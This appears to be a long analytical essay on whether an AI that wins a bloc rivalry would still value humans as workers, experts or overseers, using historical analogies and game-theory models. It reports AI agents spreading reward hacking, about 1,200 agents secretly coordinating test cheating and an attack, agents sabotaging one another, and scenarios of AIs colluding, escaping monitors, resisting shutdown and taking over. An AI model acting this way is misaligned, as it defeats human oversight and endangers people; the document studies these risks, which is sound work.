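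Lee's example also removes everyone at once. A victor would more likely take over plants that were still running and could learn from their staff. The staff would have the most leverage at the start, before the victor had watched them deal with many breakdowns. They could try to keep it by refusing to work in front of cameras, but they would have to refuse together and early. If a war destroyed the plants or scattered their staff, the victor would face something closer to Lee's problem, and the few experts it could find would be very valuable.

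The rivalry would probably push both blocs to record this know-how sooner, just as it would push them to automate other work. The workers who have it might earn a great deal for a few years by teaching it to machines that could then replace them.

### German scientists after 1945

When Germany surrendered in May 1945, the winners wanted what its scientists knew. Between 1945 and 1959, the United States brought over more than 1,600 German scientists, engineers and technicians, mostly under a program called Paperclip. In October 1946, the Soviet Union rounded up more than 2,000 specialists in a single operation and took them east with their families. These specialists made up fewer than one in 10,000 Germans.

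The American program's first stated purposes included helping to defeat Japan, and officials planned to send the Germans home after a short stay. In September 1946, as relations with the Soviet Union worsened, President Truman approved a larger program that let the Germans settle permanently, partly to keep them out of Soviet hands.

The best-known group was the roughly 120 rocket engineers who worked under Wernher von Braun, the designer of the V-2 missile. The US Army housed them at a base in Texas, where they mainly helped launch captured V-2s and had little money for anything new. In 1950, the year the Korean War began, the Army moved them to Alabama and put them to work on a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. Von Braun later led the development of the rocket that took Americans to the Moon, and ran NASA's center in Alabama until 1970.

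The Soviet Union needed its German rocket engineers for a much shorter time. They helped launch V-2s in 1947, and by late 1948 Soviet engineers had built and flown their own copy. The Germans kept drawing up designs on an island northwest of Moscow, but they had little part in building anything, and nearly all had gone home by the end of 1953. Soviet officials kept some specialists away from secret work before releasing them, so that their knowledge would be out of date by the time they reached the West.

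The difference came mostly from what each country wanted from its Germans and how much it trusted them. The Soviet Union wanted to learn what they already knew and then rely on its own engineers. The United States kept giving them new problems and trusted them enough to make them citizens. Von Braun's group was still valuable after 20 years, long after the Army had learned everything about the V-2, because it could keep solving new problems.

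In both countries, the demand for German engineers came largely from the new rivalry. If the wartime allies had stayed friends, neither would have had much use for long-range missiles or any reason to keep the engineers from the other. German know-how also had peaceful uses, but the winners could often copy the technology without hiring the people who developed it. An American soldier, Jack Mullin, sent home two German tape recorders and 50 reels of tape, and American companies were soon making their own.

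Intelligence followed the same pattern. Britain held ten German nuclear physicists in a country house for six months and secretly recorded their conversations, partly to learn how close Germany had come to an atomic bomb. Germany had not come close, and Britain then let the physicists return there. Reinhard Gehlen, who had run the German army's intelligence on the Soviet Union, was useful for much longer because the Soviet Union was now America's enemy. He surrendered to the Americans with copies of his files and was soon running a spy network for them.

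An AI victor would, by definition, face no other power ready to become its next rival, unless its own coalition split. Much of the losing side's know-how would also be in computer files and AI models, which the victor could copy without recruiting anyone.

Even valuable experts weren't always free to leave. Nikolaus Riehl, a German chemist who helped the Soviet atomic program produce pure uranium, received a Stalin Prize and a country house but couldn't leave the Soviet Union until 1955.

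### Would a victor want to study people?

A victor might still want to learn about people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building AI whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which starts out uncertain what they are. It would have to learn them mostly from how people behave, and it could never finish, because preferences change and new choices keep appearing.

Information about people's preferences would be valuable to such a victor only because it already wanted to serve them. It would still look after people who had nothing else to offer, and it wouldn't look after people any less because their preferences were easy to predict. If the victor served only a small group of owners, it would need to know only what those owners wanted.

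A victor that only wanted to know what people are like would need to study few of them. A random poll of 1,000 people is usually accurate to within about three percentage points, whether the population is a million or 8 billion. The margin falls to about one point with 10,000 people and a tenth of a point with a million. Finding rare traits can take a larger sample. If a trait occurs once in a million people, an AI would have to examine about 3 million to have a 95% chance of finding at least one person with it. That is still less than 0.04% of the world's population, and the AI might be able to use medical records or stored DNA instead.

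When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he argued that an extremely curious AI would want to keep humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without them. The argument works only if the AI would find people more interesting than whatever else it could make from the same land and energy. It might, but it could also satisfy its curiosity with a small population or detailed simulations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in 2014 that an AI might simulate human minds to learn about psychology, and that the simulated people could suffer.

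People might also be useful as examples of minds that evolved. If a victor expected to meet aliens, it might study humans to learn how such minds tend to think and bargain. Nate Soares has suggested that an AI might save records of human minds to sell to aliens who cared about them. Both ideas are very speculative, and neither requires living people once the records are good enough. If the victor feared the aliens, its interest in humans would be preparation for another contest, much as America's interest in Gehlen was.

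Being worth studying does not guarantee good treatment. Laboratories keep millions of mice because researchers learn a lot from them, and many of the experiments kill the mice. Chimpanzees did better once they became less useful. In 2011, an expert committee concluded that most American medical research on chimpanzees was unnecessary, and by the end of 2015 the National Institutes of Health had decided to retire all the chimpanzees it owned. They could go to sanctuaries because people cared about them and were willing to pay for their upkeep.

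## Would a victor want people to check its AIs?

An expert who has taught an AI to write contracts may have nothing left to teach it, but somebody still has to check the contracts for as long as the AI writes them.

People could vouch for a bloc to outsiders, such as a government deciding whether to sell it chips. They could act as neutral inspectors who report whether rival blocs are keeping an agreement. Or they could look for disloyalty and error inside a single bloc. Vouching needs outsiders to persuade and neutral inspection needs at least two blocs, so both would lose most of their value once one bloc had won. Disloyalty and error inside the winning bloc would still be dangers, and they might be the most serious ones it faced.

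A victorious coalition would want people to check its member AIs, but it would not want them to be able to overrule the coalition as a whole, because anyone who could stop the whole coalition would be a threat to it.

### Vouching for a bloc

In December 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The agreement is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

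AI companies already test their own models. An auditor is useful to them largely because outsiders may not believe a company's reports about itself, so the auditor has to be independent. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics have singled out people at METR, which says it takes no money from those companies. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. It may be hard to find someone who knows enough to audit an AI company but has no ties to one.

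A victor would have no government to persuade. It might still want an auditor's endorsement if it depended on workers who would otherwise refuse to help, but the endorsement would be valuable only as long as the victor needed their labor.

### Why a race makes blocs check less

Checking an AI takes time, and a bloc in a close race has little to spare. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) modeled this problem.

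In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, is 0 if a team doesn't care who succeeds, and 1 if it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team chooses

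s = μ / (en),

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

With μ and enmity (e) both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. If enmity is 0.5, two teams choose full safety. A team with no competitors would also choose full safety, because it would gain nothing by cutting corners. The end of a rivalry could therefore make a bloc more willing to spend time on checks.

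Armstrong and his coauthors also found that information can increase the risk of disaster. If all the capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them. With an enmity of 1, a team with a lead of 0.1 takes a 90% risk of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk with two teams is 67%, compared with 50% when no team knows any team's capabilities. Honest inspectors who published what each bloc's AI could do might therefore make a race more dangerous. They could avoid this by reporting only whether each bloc had kept its promises.

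Signs of this pressure appeared in 2026. In Mills's *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026), industry insiders say the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said AI development needed to slow down, but Huamani and Chan's *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition at home and abroad among the obstacles. Two researchers quoted in Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) say AI companies have often failed to deploy safeguards internally.

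*AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that in February Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous models, under competitive pressure. But it also reports that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run in August, after researchers gave one of its models a "Critical" risk rating. Racing companies may still stop when the danger to themselves looks large enough.

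### The podestà of Genoa

Medieval Genoa hired outsiders to keep its leading families from fighting. The city needed the forces of two clans, the Carmadinos and the Manecianos, to win trading privileges abroad. The clans shared power through elected consuls, but civil wars broke out in the 1160s and again from 1189 to 1194. In *Building a State*, the economic historian Avner Greif examines the office that ended the fighting.

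In 1194, the Holy Roman emperor wanted Genoa's fleet for an attack on Sicily. The Carmadinos refused to contribute and threatened to set up a rival government. The emperor's agent then proposed that a podestà, a governor from outside the city, rule Genoa, and both clans joined the campaign. When the first podestà died during the campaign, the Genoese chose his successor themselves and defied the emperor, who refused to recognize the new podestà.

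The podestà led the army, judged cases and ran the administration, usually for one year. He brought enough soldiers to tip a fight between two evenly matched clans but not enough to conquer the city. Suppose each clan had a strength of 40 and the podestà had 15. A clan that attacked the other would face a combined strength of 55. The victim had to fight too, because the podestà would not take on the attacker alone.

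The podestà was weak, so he had little reason to believe an attacking clan that offered to pay for his help. Once the clan controlled Genoa, it would never pay him more than it would cost to drive him out. If driving him out cost 30 and his salary was 100, he did better by staying neutral. The city also paid him only if no clan dominated Genoa when his term ended.

Other rules kept him from forming local ties. A council with members from each part of the city selected him, so that no clan could control the choice. He and his close relatives could not socialize with the Genoese, marry there, buy property or trade. At the end of his term, auditors spent fifteen days examining his conduct and could fine him. He then had to leave and stay away for several years, but a good reputation could win him a post in another city. These rules prohibited much the same ties that critics of AI evaluators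 worry about today.

The system lasted until 1339. Genoa's long-distance trade grew by at least 6% a year between 1191 and 1214, compared with 3% over the previous three decades, though peace may not have been the only reason. But the podestà never disarmed the clans. Each clan had to stay strong in case the other attacked, and both had more to gain from seizing the city as Genoa became richer. After 1339, the office could no longer keep the peace, and Genoa had 39 revolts and civil wars in the next 200 years.

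The Visconti clan dominated Pisa before the city introduced a podestà in 1190. By 1199, the clan had regained power and controlled the podestà's office as well. Pisa began to appoint outsiders to the office only after the Visconti fought a war with another clan in 1237. In many other Italian cities, a single lord took power and often kept the podestà as a judge or administrator he chose himself. These cities still needed judges, but a lord with no equal didn't need them to be neutral.

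Unlike the podestà, people inspecting two AI blocs might have no force that could change the outcome of a fight. In that case, they could only report a violation and leave the injured bloc to respond. The blocs might also inspect each other. In September 2026, Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers could review each other's models, although Curi notes that some people think their fierce competition makes this unlikely.

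### Guards who couldn't take the throne

Rulers have also used outsiders to protect themselves from their own side. In 988, the Byzantine emperor Basil II was fighting a rebellion by one of his generals when the ruler of Kiev sent him about 6,000 warriors. The Varangian Guard grew out of this force and protected emperors for centuries. Unlike a general from a great Byzantine family, a foreign guardsman had no local following and little chance of being accepted as emperor. Byzantine and Chinese emperors also gave high offices to eunuchs, partly because a eunuch could not found a dynasty.

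Such outsiders were safe to employ only while something kept them from ruling. The sultans of Egypt bought enslaved boys from the steppes north of the Black Sea and trained them as soldiers, known as Mamluks, who had no local families to favor. In 1250, the Mamluks killed the sultan and took over the country. People who couldn't run a victor's AIs or defeat them would be safer to employ than the Mamluks were.

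However, a harmless guard may also be a poor one. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model a ruler choosing a minister whom an enemy might try to win over. Treason is a better gamble for an able minister than for a less able one, because he can tell a strong enemy from a weak one and so knows when treason is likely to succeed. Rulers in danger therefore tend to choose loyal but mediocre ministers, while secure rulers can risk employing talented ones.

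This suggests that human overseers could lose value as a victor became more secure. While the victor feared a plot among its AIs, it might accept slower or less accurate checks from people, because people would be less likely to join the plot. Once that fear faded, accuracy would matter more. But a coalition whose members distrusted one another might never feel secure, even with no outside rivals left.

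### Could AIs check one another?

Other AIs are the obvious substitute for human overseers. In Mohseni's Proposition 7, aligned AIs leave a share x of their resources to people, and misaligned ones leave nothing. AIs spread in proportion to the resources they keep, so the misaligned ones have an advantage. Monitors catch a misaligned AI with probability q and take a fraction σ of its resources, so its expected loss is σq. Misaligned AIs spread if σq is less than x.

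Now suppose the monitors come from the same population, and misaligned monitors never catch anyone. If a share z of the population is misaligned, the chance of detection falls from q to q(1 − z). Misaligned AIs then take over once their share exceeds

z = 1 − x/(σq).

For example, suppose x is 10%, monitors would catch half of the misaligned AIs if all the monitors were aligned, and the penalty is 40% of resources. The tipping point is 1 − 0.1/(0.4 × 0.5), or 50% misaligned. If 40% of the AIs are misaligned, monitors catch 30% of them. The misaligned AIs then lose 12% on average, more than the 10% they save by leaving people nothing, so they die out. If 60% are misaligned, monitors catch only 20% of them, and the misaligned AIs take over because their average loss is only 8%.

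A victor that didn't care about people could have the same problem with members that kept resources they owed the coalition. x would then be the share that loyal members contributed.

Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they check. In the example, people who caught only 30% of misaligned AIs would at first be worse monitors than the AIs. But their detection rate would not fall as misalignment spread, and the expected loss of 12% would drive out misaligned AIs whatever their starting share. If people caught fewer than 25%, even a few misaligned AIs could spread. Mohseni thinks detection may weaken as AI becomes more capable, so people's detection rate could fall below 25%.

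*Interactive Alignment* (2026) presents a more hopeful view of AIs policing themselves. In its model, a population of AIs that enforce norms on one another can keep providing for people and drive out small numbers of AIs that behave differently. This is compatible with Mohseni's result that a mostly aligned population can police itself. Neither result shows how a population already past the tipping point could recover without outside help.

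People could also reward good behavior instead of punishing bad behavior. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds that alignment can erode once human control ends unless people keep offering benefits that favor aligned AIs. To offer such benefits, people would need to know which AIs were aligned and still have something those AIs wanted.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

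Mohseni's misaligned AIs spread because they keep more resources, but AI agents can also pick up bad behavior from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by breaking its instructions. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

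Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier work. Among agents that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer checked the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Catching the cheats was not enough to stop cheating from spreading. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated themselves.

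Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share who cheated reached only 12%. An overseer may therefore need the power to warn other agents as well as reject bad work.

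The results may not apply to other kinds of misconduct. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rules.

The results also don't show that the outside monitors have to be human. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat. A victor could have one family of AI models check another, although Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

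A checker with different weaknesses can be useful even if it is less accurate. Suppose an AI misses 10% of serious errors. A second copy of the same AI may miss the same ones. A person who misses half of the errors, independently of the AI, would reduce the share that both miss to 5%. A different AI that missed 20%, also independently, would reduce it to 2%. People would then be worth adding only if they caught errors that both AIs missed.

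### Reading minds

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AIs could inspect one another's minds or jointly build a trusted successor. If so, the AIs might not need outside monitors. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that AIs too hard to inspect might redesign themselves so that others could verify their honesty. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this could take a lot of work, but they think reliable trust would justify it.

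If they are right, a victor would have no use for people as a check on disloyalty. Present methods of reading an AI's mind are much cruder. In the cheating experiments, Vaid trained a probe, a simple test of a model's internal activity, to detect whether a small open model had registered that cheating was allowed. The scale ran from 0 for agents working alone to 1 for agents told they could cheat. Agents that saw a cheat labeled as accepted averaged 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without a label averaged 0.35, with overlapping margins of error. A coalition could hardly rely on such a measurement for its survival, but its AIs might develop far better ones.

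People could use such tools too, but only if they had some way of knowing that the tools were reliable.

### What if people can't follow the work?

The main objection to human oversight is that people who can't understand what they are checking add nothing, however honest and independent they are. If a victor's AIs propose 1,000 plans, 20 of them harmful, a reviewer who blocks 80% of the harmful plans and 2% of the harmless ones stops 16 harmful plans and about 20 harmless ones. A reviewer who blocks 5% of both kinds does no better than blocking plans at random.

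The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) reports that advanced AI is exposing the limits of today's testing systems. Eric Syphard, the head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations focus on performance and leave out important questions, such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities.

People can sometimes check an AI's answer without understanding how the AI reached it. Someone who couldn't design a bridge can see whether it holds a test load, and a program can check every step of a mathematical proof that is too long for anyone to read. But a victor could run that program without human help, so having a person run it would help only if the victor feared that its own AIs might tamper with the check.

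In that case, people would be useful like a second key holder at a bank. A thief has to get past both key holders, even if the second knows no more about money than the first. The comparison fails if the AIs under inspection build the tools people rely on, because one disloyal AI could then hold both keys. People would need tools they could build or test themselves.

A victor could test whether its human overseers were worth keeping by planting known faults in the work and counting how many the humans caught that its AIs missed. It could also keep only the best overseers. Genoa needed just one podestà at a time, with a small staff, to watch over one of the largest cities in Europe.

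## Does it matter how the rivalry ends?

A victor needs people to watch its AIs only if those AIs might turn on one another, and that risk depends partly on how it won. A rivalry could end in conquest, a merger or a truce, or a coalition could win and then split. The table shows how each ending affects the value of human contributions. Under any of these endings, robots could replace people and reduce the value of contributions that would otherwise last.

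| How the rivalry ends | Contest value | Bidding effect | Lasting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | Ends | Ends | Continues, and repairs may be worth more if the war did damage |
| Merger | Ends, possibly before people know | Ends | Continues, except where the two blocs' needs overlap |
| Monitored truce | Continues in part, because the truce may fail | Continues unless the blocs agree on what to pay | Continues |
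| Victory, then a split | Returns if people still have something to offer | Returns on the same condition | Continues |

Conquest and merger differ most for people who helped the losing side. After a conquest, anyone who lent the loser money has a claim on a bloc that no longer exists, whereas a merged bloc could still honor the claim. But a merged bloc might need only one figurehead and one team of auditors, for example, even if each bloc used to have its own. It would still have two blocs' worth of power lines to repair.

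### An arms race that ends in a merger

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about the next few years of AI, gives the fullest account of a merger in one of its two endings. In this ending, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has an AI, Agent-4, that seems to be working against it. A committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4, partly because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals instead of the company's.

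By 2028, only the leading Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, understands what Agent-5 is doing. The two AIs have different goals, but they agree to support each other against people. Each country's AI then persuades its own military that the other country is building terrifying weapons.

To build weapons faster, both countries create special economic zones, where AI plans production and governments waive the usual rules. Investors put in trillions of dollars. Many people who have lost their jobs to AI come to work there for "eye-popping salaries", and Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones are making a million robots a month.

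These workers earn high wages from a rivalry that the AIs have already settled between themselves. Governments and investors still believe in the arms race, so they keep paying for speed. The AIs still need the workers, but only to build the robots that will replace them. Workers in these zones can't tell from their pay that the AIs no longer want their help against each other.

In 2029, the AIs propose a peace agreement under which a new AI, Consensus-1, will replace them both. The governments think Consensus-1 will serve the people of both countries, but it pursues a compromise between the two AIs' goals, and no other AI is left to oppose it.

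In the scenario, two AIs could do this without trusting each other because each side replaces its old AI gradually while the other side watches. Suppose each side has 100 units of strength, and one breaks the agreement when the new AI already runs 30 of its units. The cheater has 70 units against those 30 and the other side's 100. Cheating becomes a worse option as the replacement proceeds. But both sides would need to be able to check the new AI's goals, which nobody can do today.

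International monitors also watch the replacement, but they don't discover that the new AI, designed by the AIs they needed to check, has the wrong goals.

By late 2029, people realize they are obsolete. A few niche industries still sell to the robot economy, but most people live on a generous basic income or go through the motions of their old jobs. Early investors in the zones have become trillionaires. Consensus-1 still asks permission to build on land outside the zones, and gets it easily because it has captured the governments and the media. In mid-2030, it decides people are too much of an obstacle and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

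Property and approval therefore outlast most human labor in this story, but only briefly. Consensus-1 tolerates both because it is very cautious and grows stronger while it waits. It also keeps scans of its victims' brains, so it has their data without needing them alive. Later, bioengineered, humanlike creatures look at reports all day and approve of everything, which satisfies one of Agent-4's drives. An AI that wanted approval but didn't care who gave it could create its own approvers.

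The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It is presented as one of many possible futures, and it compares writing its later parts to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. It illustrates in detail how a merger could happen but provides little evidence of how likely one is.

The authors have also revised their timing. In November 2025, they added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, but that their median forecasts were somewhat later. By July 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to a summary of an interview with him (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

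### Mergers that people can interrupt or join

A merger between AIs is less dangerous to people who still control the computers. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is set during a close race between several American companies. OpenBrain's AI, Agent-4, expects the company to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. It then joins the leading Chinese AI in something like a "corporate merger". Hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs work throughout the Chinese company, so that neither can betray the other.

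People interrupt this merger within weeks. After American tests suggest that Agent-4 is dangerous, the Chinese company freezes every copy it is running. Agent-4 has already escaped to other computers, but it needs far more computing power than it can find there. It offers itself to dozens of governments, which have data centers and armies. The merger made the two AIs more capable but didn't give Agent-4 a secure supply of hardware, so it still has to win people over.

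A merger could also include people. In the same scenario, Agent-4 considers taking over the world or making a deal with humans, and chooses a strategy that would help with either. According to a reader's comment on a forum copy of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the eventual treaty limits Agent-4 to 25% of the resources in space and the Chinese AI to 50%, and leaves the rest for people to trade and distribute. A new AI enforces these limits. If that AI's goals included the treaty, people could keep their share even after they had nothing left to contribute.

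### A truce with inspectors

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out what they think should happen instead. In the plan, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's work, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040. *Plan A* puts the chance of this or something like it at 5 to 20%. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under the plan.

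Under such a truce, human help would keep some contest value because the rivalry might resume. In the even contest described earlier, a bloc gained about 91 from having a group of people on its side instead of the rival's. If the truce had a 10% chance of failing, the group would still have a contest value of about 9, plus the 5 it added to output.

The plan is meant to make a collapse of the deal less dangerous by returning both sides to where they started. They would destroy the data centers they had built since signing it, so that they couldn't resume the race with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. But if they kept the robots they had built in the meantime, they would need human workers much less in a second race than in the first.

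AI still replaces people at work after the truce. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037, and the rest live on a dividend the government pays every citizen. They can rely on it because people still run the government. A truce between two blocs of AIs with no human owners would not give people that protection.

Inspection would also require relatively few people. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centers that countries could declare, and monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data center. Kokotajlo imagines hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, much as American and Soviet officials planned the war against Germany together while still spying on each other. Their work would be important, but it would give very few people bargaining power.

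### When the winners have to fear one another

People might remain useful after a victory if the winners needed them as protection against each other. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006, revised 2008) develops the relevant theory. In its model, each player has some power, and a group with a large enough share of the total can expel everyone else. Players can't make binding promises not to expel a partner later.

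Players therefore look ahead before they expel anyone. A coalition is self-enforcing if no group inside it is both strong enough to expel the rest and safe from a further split. One can find which coalitions last by starting with the smallest and working up.

Suppose two AIs have 48 and 42 units of power, people have 10, and members of a group can expel the others if they hold more than half of the group's power. A player alone is safe because nobody is left to expel it, but a group of two is not stable, since the stronger player has more than half of their combined power and can expel the weaker.

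| Group | Total power | Stronger or strongest member's share | Lasts if expulsion takes more than 50%? | Lasts if it takes more than 60%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both AIs | 90 | 53% | No | Yes |
| Stronger AI and people | 58 | 83% | No | No |
| Weaker AI and people | 52 | 81% | No | No |
| All three | 100 | 48% | Yes | No |

The two AIs could easily expel people, but the weaker AI would then be alone with a partner strong enough to expel it. The weaker AI does better to refuse, so all three stay together. This fits the paper's general result that under majority rule, coalitions of three can last, but coalitions of two last only if both players have exactly equal power.

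Riker's size principle would favor a coalition of the weaker AI and people, because their combined 52 is just enough to win. But people would be foolish to join, because the AI could expel them next.

The stronger AI holds 53.3% of the two AIs' combined power. If expulsion requires a larger share, for example more than 60%, the stronger AI can't overpower the weaker one, so the two are safe together and can drop people without risk. People are protected only if a fairly small advantage is enough to win a fight.

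A stronger AI might still lose a war. By Tullock's simple formula, the first in the earlier comparison, an AI with a strength of 48 has a 53% chance of beating one with 42. If the two had divided the world in proportion to their strength, the stronger would already have 53% of it, so attacking would gain it nothing on average, and any war damage would leave it worse off. With a more decisive version of the formula (m = 3), its chance of winning is about 60%, and it would gain by attacking only if the war destroyed less than about 11% of the prize. The weaker AI might therefore feel safe enough without people.

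People's power also has to be usable in a fight. It might come from armies, or from control of power plants that both AIs need. If that power fell below 6, the stronger AI would have more than half of the total and could expel the other two at once. If both AIs doubled their power in a year while people's stayed at 10, the stronger AI would gain that majority after about nine months. The weaker AI would have good reason to help people keep up, since it would be expelled with them, but it might find it easier to catch up with the stronger AI.

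A small third AI whose power is 10 could protect the weaker AI just as well as people do. People might be more attractive partners if they were less likely to become a threat, though they would also respond more slowly in a crisis.

With three large AIs, the result can be good for people. Suppose the AIs have powers of 30, 28 and 27, people have 15, and a group with more than half the power can again expel the rest. Any three of the four could form a lasting coalition. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that members prefer a coalition that gives them a larger share of its power, so the two weaker AIs choose people as their third partner and expel the strongest AI. The AI with 28 then has 40% of the coalition's power, compared with 33% if the three AIs had expelled people. People are useful partners because they have enough power to keep the coalition from splitting but take a smaller share than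 another AI would.

All of this depends on the AIs being unable to bind themselves to an agreement. If they could merge into a joint successor, as in *AI 2027*, there would be no weaker AI left to protect. The weaker AI would also not need people if each AI kept enough power over the other. Two AIs that think much faster than people might agree on such an arrangement before people knew the AIs were negotiating.

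### Would copies of one model split?

The winning coalition might consist of thousands of copies of the same AI. In *AI 2027*, 400,000 copies of Agent-5 share a memory and work almost as a single mind. Individual copies of its predecessor don't mind being shut down, although the group tries to survive. If real AIs were like this, the winning coalition would have no internal rivals for people to balance against each other.

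The best evidence on how large groups of AI agents work together comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that found a way to communicate even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 95% were copies of one research model. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat on a test, and about 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face.

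The agents organized themselves quickly. One became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. When METR picked 30 agents at random, nine had done work that traced back to the coordinator. The agents assigned owners to shared tools and let one another veto risky actions. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, which could prove who had sent a message but not that the sender would keep its word.

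Some agents risked failing their own tests to gather information for the others. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, calls this "enlightened self-sacrifice" and worries that AI systems coordinate better and much faster than people.

The agents that made sacrifices often had little to lose, though. Agents recruiting volunteers looked for those with little computing budget left, and told some that they had already spoiled their own scores. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments withdrew because the risk to its own test seemed too high. Coordination also sometimes failed. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto an important step, and another found that somebody had changed its work after it had told everyone to wait.

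The agents also had little to fight over, since they were all trying to fool the same scoring system and a trick that worked for one would help the rest. Winners who have to divide the world's resources would have much more to fight over. One OpenAI researcher told METR that training to collaborate might explain some of the behavior. METR relied heavily on AI to read the records, and warns that this may have made the agents seem better coordinated than they were.

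Copies of one model can fight if they have conflicting goals. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic put several Claude agents to work on the same program and told them to translate it into different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some used malicious software that copied itself, over a disagreement that was trivial compared with how to divide the world.

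Training also affects how AIs treat their competitors. In a simulation where AIs run competing vending businesses, some Claude models lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels. According to Anderson, this behavior disappeared when Anthropic removed certain training, including training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. If rival AI blocs formed similar cartels, they could hold down what they pay for human help.

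Whether a victor's AIs would split therefore seems to depend more on their goals than on whether they came from the same model. Copies of one model might need people to prevent conflict between them if each served a different owner, but they would have much less to fight about if they all had the same goal. A victor would have good reason to make sure they shared one.
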